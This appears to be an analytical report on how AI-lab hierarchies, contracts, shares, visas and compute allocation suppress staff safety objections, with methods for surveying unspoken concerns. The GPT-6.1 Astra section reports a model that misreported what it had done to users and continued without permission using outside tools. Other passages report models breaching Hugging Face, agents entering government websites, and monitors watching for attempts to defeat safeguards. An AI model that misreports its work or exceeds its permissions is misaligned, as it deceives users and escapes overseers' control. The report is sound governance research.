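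The third study was an experiment with a scenario that resembles a safety objection. Dai and colleagues asked 185 people to unscramble sentences about either obedience or equality. Participants then imagined being engineers whose supervisor wanted to cut the cost of a building by changing its design, which would make it less safe, though not enough to cause an accident. On a seven-point scale of willingness to argue for the original design, the obedience group averaged 5.17 and the equality group 5.71. The obedience group also reported more fear of authority. So even a brief reminder of hierarchy had some effect, although both groups leaned towards arguing.

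The fourth study compared 210 Chinese participants with 211 Americans. On communication with superiors, the Chinese participants averaged 2.12 out of 5 and the Americans 3.85. This gap deserves little weight, because the Chinese participants in the first two studies averaged 3.71 and 3.79 on the same scale, close to the American figure. Dai and colleagues do not explain why the Chinese score fell so far. Reversing the scale would turn 2.12 into 3.88, so a scoring error is possible. The gap in fear of authority (3.37 against 2.74) is more believable, because the earlier Chinese samples had similar levels of fear.

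The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Knoll and colleagues asked about fear of bad consequences, while Dai and colleagues asked about discomfort around people of high rank, which someone can feel without expecting any penalty. Most of Dai's evidence also compares individuals within China, while Knoll's compares countries. Within a country, more deferential people may be more nervous around their bosses, even if people in more deferential countries are no more afraid of punishment on average.

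### Hierarchy on Himalayan expeditions

Deference can also help a group to act together. Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky studied 5,104 Himalayan expeditions with 30,625 climbers from 56 countries. The expeditions took place between 1905 and 2012, according to the German broadcaster DW. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical values got more climbers to the summit, and also had more climbers die. INSEAD's *The power of hierarchy in high-pressure situations* reports that the pattern held after the researchers controlled for environmental conditions, attitudes to risk and other features of the expeditions and countries. The pattern appeared among groups but not solo climbers, which suggests that the cause lay in how people worked together.

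The researchers also questioned expert climbers from 27 countries, who expected a team with a hierarchical culture to coordinate better but to have less psychological safety and share less information. A lab rushing to meet a launch date might face the same trade-off, because clear authority would help it meet the date but make staff less likely to raise reasons for delay.

However, the climbers described what they expected to happen, and the expedition records do not show who noticed a danger and kept quiet. The link between silence and the deaths is therefore an inference, as it is in claims about national culture and airline accidents. The study also used the values of climbers' home countries rather than the way each leader ran an expedition. The study is better evidence that hierarchy has both benefits and dangers than that any nationality is unsafe.

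### From a country's average to one person

A national average is a poor guide to an individual engineer because people within a country differ so much. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries and 20% between them. For the motives in Knoll's study, the share between countries was only 5% to 8%.

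A rough calculation shows what these percentages mean for a pair of colleagues. Suppose deference follows a bell curve in each country and has a total variance of 1. If 20% of the variance lies between countries, the standard deviation of the country averages is √0.2, or 0.45, and the standard deviation among people within a country is √0.8, or 0.89. Two countries whose averages are two standard deviations apart, slightly more than the gap between the United States and China on Hofstede's index, then differ by 0.89 on average. The difference between two people chosen at random, one from each country, has a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of √2 times the within-country standard deviation, or 1.26.

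The person from the higher-scoring country would be the more deferential in about 76% of such pairs, so a manager who relied on nationality would be wrong about 24% of the time. For silence out of fear, where only 5% of the variance is between countries, the manager would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The gap in beliefs about power distance between the Chinese and American participants in Dai's fourth study was larger than in either case, but nationality would still give the wrong answer for about one pair in seven.

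These figures hold only if people are chosen at random, and labs don't hire that way. Someone who studies abroad and then joins an AI company may differ from the average citizen of their home country in many ways, including their attitude to authority. Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes than of countries. Two machine learning researchers from different countries could have more in common at work than either has with a compatriot in another profession.

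### Many nationalities under one management

Frontier labs recruit internationally, so a junior researcher and her manager often come from different countries. The cultural difference between them may matter more than where either one comes from. *Speaking Out and Speaking Up in Multicultural Settings* (Ng, Van Dyne and Ang, 2019) studied 205 employees of an organisation with offices in 43 countries. It measured the cultural distance between each employee and supervisor using four of Hofstede's national scores, including power distance. Supervisors rated how much each employee spoke up, and peers rated each employee's "cultural intelligence", the ability to work well with people from other cultures.

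Employees spoke up less to culturally distant supervisors (a standardised effect of −0.17). The effect was stronger among those with low cultural intelligence (−0.29) and not statistically significant among those with high cultural intelligence (−0.07). Ng and colleagues argue that people from different cultures have different ideas of how to raise a suggestion properly, so employees are less sure that a suggestion to a culturally distant supervisor will work. In their data, employees with low cultural intelligence tended to doubt that such a supervisor would take their ideas seriously, though this explained only a small part of the effect. In a separate study of 303 students in Singapore, cultural distance from teammates had no overall effect on how much students spoke out to them, but it again reduced speaking out among those with low cultural intelligence.

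This kind of distance works in both directions, so an American who reports to a Chinese manager may be as hesitant as a Chinese engineer who reports to an American. Some employees who seem silent may also have spoken up and been misunderstood. If the engineer asks "Would it be worth looking at this again before Thursday?", she may believe she has objected to the launch, while her manager hears a routine question. The workplace study relied on supervisors' ratings, so it could not distinguish employees who said nothing from those whose supervisors missed the point. It also measured suggestions for change rather than warnings, which may be harder to deliver.

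Immigration status can make foreign staff cautious, whatever their culture or attitude to authority. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa, a common route for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. If dismissed, she could therefore lose both her income and her right to stay. In the speaking-up inequality, the visa raises L, the harm that a penalty would do.

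Visa dependence is easy to confuse with power distance, because many sponsored engineers come from India and China, which both score high on Hofstede's index. None of the cross-national studies in this section separates the two, and direct evidence on visas and safety objections at AI labs is lacking. A lab could help separate them by comparing colleagues from the same country who do and do not have permanent residence. If only the sponsored staff are reluctant to object, training them to be more assertive will not solve the problem. The lab could address the risk to their visas by committing to keep sponsoring anyone who has raised a concern while it investigates, or by providing access to an immigration lawyer who does not report to the company.

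### What is known about Chinese labs

Evidence about voice inside Chinese AI labs is very thin. The research on Chinese workplaces comes from other settings, such as the manufacturer Knoll studied and Dai's online panels. Huang and colleagues offer advice to managers in China, but their data covered Taiwan and Singapore, not the mainland. They also cite a survey of 112 small Chinese firms with quality management programmes, only 47% of which had schemes to involve employees. That survey dates from 2004 and may be a poor guide to a software company today.

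Accounts from the labs mostly come from people at the top. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng described a company with little hierarchy, where staff could use the computing cluster for their own ideas without approval. But founders are poorly placed to know whether junior staff feel free to contradict them, and the freedom to try ideas doesn't show that staff can delay a launch. Power distance scores also don't measure the legal or political risks that employees in China may face if they take a concern outside the company. An assessor has no sound basis for assuming that staff at a Chinese lab withhold more or fewer safety objections than staff at an American one.

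### Which adjustments the evidence supports

The best-supported adjustment is for a lab to check, before relying on an internal channel in a high power distance country, whether staff there believe their managers want to hear objections. If they don't, the lab should change how those managers behave before it publicises the channel. It should also show staff there that past objections have altered decisions, since the motive for silence most consistently linked with power distance is resignation, the sense that speaking up won't change anything. It should not assume that staff who don't complain about being left out have nothing to add.

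When a manager and a subordinate come from different cultures, the manager can specify exactly how to state an objection, for example by asking the engineer to write "I would postpone" in the first line if that is her view. This takes almost no effort, and the manager does not have to guess which of them has the more deferential background. Most of these measures would probably help in a low power distance country too, so there is little reason to limit them to particular offices or nationalities.

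Judging individuals by their nationality is stereotyping. That includes assuming that an engineer from Shanghai will defer, passing her over for a role that would require her to challenge a launch, or attributing her silence to her upbringing when she may be worried about her visa. Assuming that British or American staff will speak up without encouragement is equally a stereotype. Most of Milliken's interviewees in the United States had kept quiet at least once. The lab should ask the engineer and a colleague from Manchester the same questions.

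## Tracing who hears an objection and who can stop a launch

Labs' published safety policies describe part of how an objection reaches someone who can act on it. They mostly leave out pay, contracts and access to computing power, which affect what staff stand to lose by objecting and how much evidence they can gather.

### A procedure for mapping a lab

Start with one objection to one decision, because a lab may let different people stop a training run, an internal deployment and a release. "This model did too well on the network test to launch on Thursday" is specific enough to follow. Trace it from the person who saw the problem to the first person who can stop the work, and ask the same questions about everyone on the way:

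1. Can this person stop the work, or only recommend that somebody else stop it?
2. Can they reject the objection, soften it or ignore it without anyone else finding out?
3. Who learns of the objection at this point, and in whose words?
4. If this person does nothing, does a second route exist, and does it avoid the same managers?
5. If nobody decides in time, does the work continue or pause?

The next step is to find out who appoints and pays the person with stop authority, and who can overrule them. The power to overrule them protects the public if it can be used to cancel a launch they approved, but endangers the public if it can be used to launch when they decided to wait.

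At the evaluation engineer's company, the model will launch on Thursday unless someone decides otherwise. If her objection must go through four managers who each pass on 70% of concerns, it has a 24% chance of reaching the chief executive. If she also uses an internal channel that delivers 60% of concerns straight to the chief executive, and the two routes work independently, the chance rises to 1 − (0.76 × 0.4), or about 70%. If the channel instead ends with the vice-president of research, who is already the last manager on the first route, the chance is only about 52%. Even a perfect channel to the vice-president couldn't raise it above 70%, because the vice-president still passes on only 70% of concerns.

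An investigator needs to draw the map twice, once from the lab's documents and once from what its staff say. For the second version, the investigator can ask several people in different teams about the last objection they remember and where it ended up. Anyone they name whom the documents don't mention belongs on the map.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who decides whether to release models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research.

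| Who | What they can do about a release | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher who finds a problem | Report a suspected breach of the framework; ask for a summary of the test results and the advice given | No stated power to delay a release |
| Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders | Ask for more evidence; recommend release, more safeguards or different conditions | The chief executive or a designee appoints its members and can decide without it |
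| The chief executive or a designee | Make the final decision and accept any remaining risk | The board can reverse the decision |
| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Review decisions and demand reports | It has to know what to ask about |
| The board | Reverse a decision or order a different course | It has to learn of the problem in time |

The framework states that the advisory group cannot "filibuster", so the group can't block a launch by withholding its advice. The chief executive or a designee also appoints the group's chair, who settles disagreements within the group. A researcher's doubts could reach the group through the report on a model's safeguards, which must mention notable limitations in the evidence. But the decision-making rules don't entitle the researcher to put an objection to the group in their own words.

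The committee's power is less clear. In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The framework, published two months later, gives the committee the right to review decisions and mentions only the board as able to reverse them. An assessor should ask OpenAI which applies, because an objection could stop a launch much faster if the committee can delay it alone than if it must first persuade the full board.

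A board may also use its formal power and fail. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, recalls that OpenAI's independent directors tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman stayed, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* still refers readers to the 2025 rules for decisions about releases. Those rules may soon be replaced, because OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The title refers to an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

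Authority to stop work is spread more widely during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

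This reverses the default at the engineer's company, because uncertainty stops the work. Anyone who wants to continue has to show that the danger isn't real, so nobody on those teams has to persuade a superior that it is. But the rule covers only what the monitors detect, so it would not help a researcher who is concerned that they are set up to detect the wrong thing. In November 2026, OpenAI also announced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. The map needs to show which staff may use it and whether they need permission first.

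Staff may be gaining a second way to raise concerns outside the management line. Also in November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements include discussions with employees and a process for resolving disputes. Their usefulness to a worried researcher depends on whether managers learn who said what, and whether an assessor who agrees can do more than publish a finding later.

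### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 text of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer must both agree that a model's safeguards are good enough to proceed. Before acting on a decision to go ahead, they must share it and the evidence for it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer also receives reports that the company has broken the policy. An objection could therefore go to either the chief executive or the officer, and either could in principle refuse to proceed.

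The value of the second signature depends on how independent the signer is. Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in 2024, is also a co-founder and the chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to dismiss than an employee and can contradict the chief executive at less risk. But someone who leads the research that produces the models may find it harder to conclude that one should be delayed. Anthropic revises the policy often, so anyone mapping the company would need to check who holds the post and what the current version lets them refuse.

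The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who hold no shares in Anthropic and elect a majority of its directors. It can change who supervises the chief executive, which could matter a great deal over several years, but it is poorly suited to stopping a launch two days away. The company's charter will show who votes on everything else, including changes to the trust's powers.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assign decisions to councils. When a model nears a dangerous level of ability, the plan for handling it goes to bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, or its Responsibility and Safety Council. The framework does not name one person who signs off a release. Because DeepMind is part of Google, a product launch can also involve managers outside DeepMind. A researcher there may therefore know which council should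 hear an objection but not who would cancel the launch.

Google's chief executive and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, rank above the councils. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, which together give them about half of all votes. Founders with that much voting power can replace directors who defy them. If a founder also runs the company, the board is therefore a weak second route for staff who want that founder's decision reversed.

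### Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs

Mark Zuckerberg is in that position at Meta, where he is chief executive and holds a majority of the votes. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework describes a leadership group that can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. It does not make clear which members could resist Zuckerberg. xAI, now SpaceXAI, published a risk management framework in 2025 that proposes to make named "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. An assessor should ask whether these owners could stop a release or would only have to write a plan. Elon Musk, who founded the company and controls it, can presumably overrule them in either case.

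Outsiders can learn almost nothing from public documents about who hears objections or who can stop a launch at the main Chinese labs. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed international commitments at the 2024 Seoul AI summit that included assigning roles and responsibilities for safety, but the commitments don't identify who holds those roles. For DeepSeek and Alibaba, outsiders can do little more than assume that the chief executive decides. An assessor with access to staff should rely on the interviews, because a lab that publishes nothing may still have a safety officer with real power, and a lab with a detailed framework may ignore it.

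### What gives rank its force

Managers who never threaten anyone can still make objections rare, because they control things that an objector needs.

Computing power is the most specific to AI. The engineer needs four days of it to find out whether her result is real. If the vice-president who wants the launch also allocates the chips, she may have to ask that same vice-president for the computing time to produce a result that could delay the launch. When OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to work on controlling highly capable AI, it pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team. Salib recounts that Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had been "struggling for compute". A team short of computing power produces fewer results that could support an objection, even if nobody tries to silence it. The same applies to headcount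 if managers with launch dates to meet decide how many people may test their models.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team almost as soon as the team's two leaders left. Salib infers from the departures, and from what the people who left wrote, that the company had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. The effect on how objections reach senior staff is easier to establish. When a company dissolves a safety team, it loses a manager whose job was to carry the team's concerns upwards, and the team's members may end up reporting to people whose work their objections would delay. However, safety researchers who sit with product teams may learn of problems sooner.

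Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a team still exists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. The Frontier Governance Framework lists a head of preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. An assessor could ask who holds that post, how many people report to them and whom they report to.

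Shares make dismissal more expensive for employees. Labs commonly pay staff partly in shares that they earn gradually, or "vest", over several years. Suppose the engineer received shares worth $1.2 million when she joined 18 months ago, vesting evenly over four years. She has earned $450,000 of them, and dismissal would cost her the other $750,000. If the company could also cancel the shares she has already earned, or stop her from ever selling them, she could lose the full $1.2 million. That power would raise L, the harm a penalty would do in the speaking-up inequality, by 60% without changing the chance that anyone penalises her.

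Managers also decide who knows what. If only a few people can see the test results, few can raise concerns about them, and a leak is easy to trace. OpenAI's framework lets employees ask for a summary of the tests and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. That would help only employees who have a reason to ask, such as a problem they already suspect.

### The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit terms

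For several years, OpenAI used contracts and shares together to keep former staff quiet. The case history *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, by the AI whistleblower support organisation AIWI, describes how this became known.

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024, worried that the company was putting speed ahead of safety. In May, he disclosed that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. He expected to lose vested shares as a result, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the shares at $1.7 million to $2 million.

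On 17 May, Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation into the exit agreements. Departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI and never to reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused, or who later broke the promise, risked losing shares they had already earned. The practice seems to have begun in 2017, and by one estimate more than 500 people may have signed. The secrecy clause helped the practice continue, because people who signed could not warn later leavers.

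OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article. The next day, Altman apologised, promised that the company would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and denied knowing about the clause that allowed it to. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the terms. OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled vested shares and never would, removed the clause from its standard exit agreement, and released people who had signed it, unless the promise was mutual.

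In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to stop enforcing such terms, create anonymous ways to report concerns, support open criticism and not retaliate. Six signed anonymously, including four current OpenAI employees. The next month, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements broke federal law. Anthropic had also included similar terms in its standard severance agreement. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

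OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October, and California passed a law in 2025 that includes protections for AI whistleblowers. Contract terms still vary between labs. The January 2026 edition of an index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, scored companies on whether they state publicly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent staff from reporting safety problems. AIWI gives the scores:

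| Company | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 |
| OpenAI | 7 |
| Google | 7 |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | 0 |

A zero means the company has disclosed no such protection. It doesn't show how the company treats people who speak up, but an employee deciding whether to object can rely only on what the company has promised.

OpenAI may also have kept a milder version of its old power. According to *Is OpenAI OK?*, a critical essay on Gwern.net, the company could still bar people from selling their vested shares as of July 2025. The essay argues that after the dispute, staff could no longer feel sure they were safe from retaliation. It offers no survey or interviews, but the argument is plausible, because shares that an employee can't sell are worth little to them, and a company can exclude someone from a sale more quietly than it can confiscate their shares.

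Exit terms mainly restrict people who have already left, but they also affect current staff. Employees who know they must either stay silent after resigning or take a large loss can't threaten to leave as credibly, so their employer has less reason to listen to them.

### How OpenAI came to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), researchers had raised concerns about the model during internal testing. It was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued without permission more often, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

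Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision in a statement, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI would not release the model. Both descriptions have some basis, because the company abandoned this version but planned to build later ones from the same base model.

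On paper, the chief executive or a designee had the authority to stop the launch, and the board could have reversed a decision to go ahead. The public account doesn't show whether Jain decided to stop the launch as the designee, recommended that decision to Altman or only announced it. It also leaves out how many managers stood between the researchers and whoever decided, and whether any of those managers wanted to go ahead.

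It is also uncertain whether the researchers' objections or a failed test stopped the launch. If OpenAI had set a pass mark in advance and the model had missed it, OpenAI might have stopped the launch even if nobody had spoken up. The Preparedness Framework contains no such mark for deception. It suggests that a case for release could include evidence of "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception, and somebody has to judge what is sufficient. Jain compared the model with its predecessor rather than with a fixed limit, which also suggests that the decision depended on judgement. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four weeks earlier, says the company had strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds", so an unpublished pass mark may have existed.

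Most likely, the tests produced evidence, researchers argued that it was serious, and someone senior agreed. If so, both the tests and the objections were needed. Three facts would settle the question: whether OpenAI wrote down a pass mark before the tests, whether the researchers objected before or after leaders saw the results, and whether anyone argued for launching.

Crossing a formal threshold does not necessarily stop a release. GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, was the first that OpenAI judged to have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. The 2025 text of the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company paused some training for two weeks, held back larger runs for longer, tightened its safeguards and then judged the model safe enough to release. GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast,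 went unreleased because its behaviour had become worse. In one set of tests, GPT-6 Astra had never tried to attack the systems around it, while the model before it had tried in 56% of cases. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, so a decline in the next version would have been conspicuous.

This case may not carry over to an engineer with one anomalous result. The researchers had test results in two areas, apparently a shared concern, and a head of safety systems who was prepared to defend the decision in public. The timing also helped them, and the same objection might have failed in a quieter month. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

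The decision did have a commercial cost. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson credits OpenAI but objects that no private company should be making this decision alone. The cancelled launch evidently did not convince everyone who knew the company that its structure worked. Within a week, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, explained in The Atlantic why he had quit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, reports Robinson's view that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

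### The case for hierarchy

If one person clearly has the authority to stop a launch, an objector has to convince only that person. Otherwise, the objector may have to convince a whole group, and it may be unclear when the group has decided. A rough calculation compares three rules for a committee of seven, assuming that members judge independently and that each has a 0.4 probability of being convinced by a warning about a real danger and a 0.1 probability of being convinced by a false alarm.

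| Rule | Chance of stopping a dangerous launch | Chance of stopping a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the seven can stop it | 97% | 52% |
| One named person decides | 40% | 10% |
| A majority must agree to stop | 29% | 0.3% |

The numbers are invented, and real committee members influence each other. Still, majority rule does worst at stopping the dangerous launch, even though it looks the most democratic. Letting anyone stop the work catches nearly every danger but also halts half of the safe launches, so managers would probably soon withdraw that power. A lab could combine the first two rules by letting any of several people impose a short pause and having one person decide what happens next. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for training alarms works somewhat like this.

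Removing formal ranks also doesn't remove power. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s, the American feminist Jo Freeman described women's liberation groups that had rejected leaders on principle. Friends who talked between meetings ended up making the decisions. Other members didn't know how to influence those decisions, and they couldn't remove the people in charge because nobody had appointed them. Freeman wanted groups to give named people specific tasks and authority, make them answerable to the group, rotate the posts and share information widely. She wrote from experience and did not measure how common the problem was. But the same thing could easily happen in a lab of thirty people where the founder and two old friends settle launches in a private chat. A new engineer there wouldn't know whom to object to, even with no layers of management above her.

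*Why and When Hierarchy Impacts Team Effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies covering 13,914 teams. It found that more hierarchical teams performed slightly worse (a correlation of −0.08) and were slightly less able to keep working together (−0.11). Differences in hierarchy accounted for less than 1% of the variation in performance.

Conflict explained the harm from hierarchy, which was worse in teams whose members had very different skills, whose membership kept changing or whose ranking could shift. There was little support for the theory that hierarchy helps by improving coordination, except that hierarchy was more useful when the task was ambiguous. AI lab teams mix specialists who can't easily check each other's work, which should make hierarchy more harmful. But they also face very ambiguous tasks, such as interpreting a strange test result two days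 before a launch, which should make hierarchy more useful.

Few, if any, of these studies concerned safety objections, and a team can perform well by ordinary measures while ignoring a danger to outsiders. The averages also treat hierarchy as one thing, but a lab can choose the parts of its hierarchy separately. It could keep one person with the authority to stop a launch, reduce the number of managers who can delay an objection before it reaches that person, and prevent anyone whose launch might be delayed from controlling pay and computing power for safety work.

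## Measuring how many concerns go unspoken

Tracing who can stop a launch shows how far up an objection could go, but not how many people never raise one. A lab can easily count the reports that reach its internal channel, but if the evaluation engineer tells nobody about her test result, her concern isn't counted.

### Why a count of reports misleads

The number of reports equals the number of concerns multiplied by the share that staff report. Two labs could each receive twelve reports in a year, one because staff reported 80% of 15 concerns and the other because staff reported 4% of 300. The first lab has few problems and staff at the second may be very afraid to speak up, but their reporting records look the same.

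Edmondson ran into this problem in a study of drug errors in hospitals, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected well-led nursing units to make fewer errors, but across eight units in two hospitals, detected error rates were higher where nurses rated their manager and colleagues highly. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the nurses' ratings then observed the units and judged how openly staff discussed mistakes. The more open units tended to have more detected errors.

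The most likely explanation is that nurses in the better-led units hid fewer errors rather than making more. The people counting errors relied partly on what nurses told them, so a unit where nurses were afraid to speak up could look safe. But eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors had actually occurred.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch found a similar pattern among companies. They used records from a firm that runs reporting systems for more than 1,000 US public companies. An increase of one standard deviation in internal reports was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlement costs over the next three years. Early reports may have let managers fix problems before they grew, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Lawsuits are also a poor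 measure of the dangers an AI lab worries about most, because many of those dangers are not illegal.

Both studies suggest that a lab should not treat a rise in reports as bad news. A lab that rewards managers for keeping the number low gives them a reason to discourage reporting.

### A survey that counts silence

To measure silence, a lab has to start with concerns and then ask what people did about them. A short anonymous survey of all staff, covering the past 12 months, could ask these questions in this order:

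| Question | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Did you seriously think that a model, test, launch or practice was too dangerous to go ahead as planned? | How many people had something to say |
| Whom did you tell: your manager, someone more senior, the internal channel, someone outside, or nobody who could act? | Voice, silence and the route people chose |
| Did you tell them how serious you thought it was? | Softened messages |
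| If you held something back, what did you expect to happen if you said it? | Fear, futility or loyalty |
| What happened to the work, and did anyone explain the decision to you? | Whether speaking had any effect |
| What happened to you afterwards, including in meetings, projects and access to computing power? | Retaliation, including the informal kind |
| How many managers are there between you and the person who could have stopped the work? | Whether silence grows with distance from the top |

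The order of the questions matters because someone who reads about reporting first may decide that a concern she never reported can't have been serious. Without the third question, people like the engineer who writes that a result is "probably noise" would count as having spoken up.

An outside organisation should hold the survey answers and withhold results for any group of fewer than about ten people. A junior evaluator on a work visa in a team of six is easy to identify from those facts. Staff also have reason to doubt promises of anonymity. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes a news report that OpenAI's security team built a custom version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages, email and documents, to identify possible leakers. A survey on the company's own systems would therefore probably miss the most frightened people, and a comment box could expose those who do answer.

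### A worked example

Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff and all of them answer a survey. In the past year, 300 had a serious concern. Of those, 180 told a manager and 12 used the internal channel. None of them told anyone else who could act.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who had a serious concern | 300 ÷ 2,000 | 15% |
| Of those, told a manager | 180 ÷ 300 | 60% |
| Of those, used the channel | 12 ÷ 300 | 4% |
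| Of those, stayed silent | 108 to 120 ÷ 300 | 36% to 40% |

The last figure is a range because the two routes may overlap. The number who stayed silent is 120 if all 12 people who used the channel had also told a manager, and 108 if none of them had. Asking people to tick every route they used would give an exact figure.

A board that sees only the channel's records learns of 12 of the 300 concerns. The board would be wrong to conclude either that staff have few worries or that 96% of worried staff are keeping quiet.

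The average can also hide differences between ranks. Suppose all 12 channel users had also told a manager, and the 300 worried people were 200 junior staff, of whom 100 spoke up, and 100 senior staff, of whom 80 did. Half of the worried junior staff stayed silent, compared with a fifth of the senior staff. Some of the gap could come from the kinds of concern each group has, so the lab should compare people with similar concerns before attributing the gap to hierarchy.

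Now suppose the channel receives 30 reports the next year. Either of these could have happened:

| | First year | Next year, if staff trust the lab more | Next year, if the lab has more problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a serious concern | 300 | 300 | 750 |
| Told a manager or used the channel | 180 | 240 | 375 |
| Used the channel | 12 | 30 | 30 |
| Stayed silent | 120 (40%) | 60 (20%) | 375 (50%) |

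In practice, many people won't answer. If 1,200 of the 2,000 respond and 180 of them had a concern, the rate among respondents is still 15%. But any number of the other 800 might have had one, so the total could be from 180 to 980, or 9% to 49% of staff. The extremes are unlikely, but fear could easily stop people with concerns from responding, and a grievance could make others especially keen to respond.

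The channel's records provide a partial check on the survey. If 12 people used the channel and 60% of staff answered the survey, about seven respondents should say they used it. If only two do, the survey is probably missing the people whose answers matter most, or those people are responding but don't trust the survey enough to tell the truth.

### Estimating what people won't admit

Admitting that they kept quiet about a safety concern can be risky for staff, particularly if company policy requires them to report dangers. A list experiment lets a lab estimate how many people would admit to this without finding out who they are.

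The lab divides its 2,000 staff at random into two groups of 1,000. The first group sees four harmless statements about the past year, such as "I changed managers" and "I spoke at an outside conference". The second group sees the same four and a fifth: "I kept a serious safety concern to myself." Each person says how many of the statements are true, but not which ones.

Suppose the first group's average is 1.90 and the second group's is 2.02. Because staff were assigned to the groups at random, the harmless statements should be true about equally often in both. Apart from random variation, the extra 0.12 must come from the fifth statement, so about 12% of staff, or 240 people, kept a concern to themselves. If only 120 people (6%) had admitted this when asked directly, about half of those who kept quiet did not admit it.

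The estimate is imprecise. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.045. The 95% margin is about plus or minus 9 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 21%, and the 6% found by asking directly could be right. The lab can make people's totals more alike by pairing harmless statements that are rarely both true of the same person. If this reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, the range narrows to between 8% and 16%.

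The method protects anyone whose total is between one and four. A total of five would reveal that the person stayed silent, so the list needs at least one statement that is true of almost nobody. The method also can't show which teams are staying silent, because the margin of error is too large for small groups. In a department of 50 people, it would be about 28 points either way, even with the smaller standard deviation. The lab also can't ask people why they stayed silent, because it doesn't know who they are. It therefore needs the ordinary survey as well, and can use the list results to judge how far to trust the survey.

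### What staff at AI labs have told researchers and reporters

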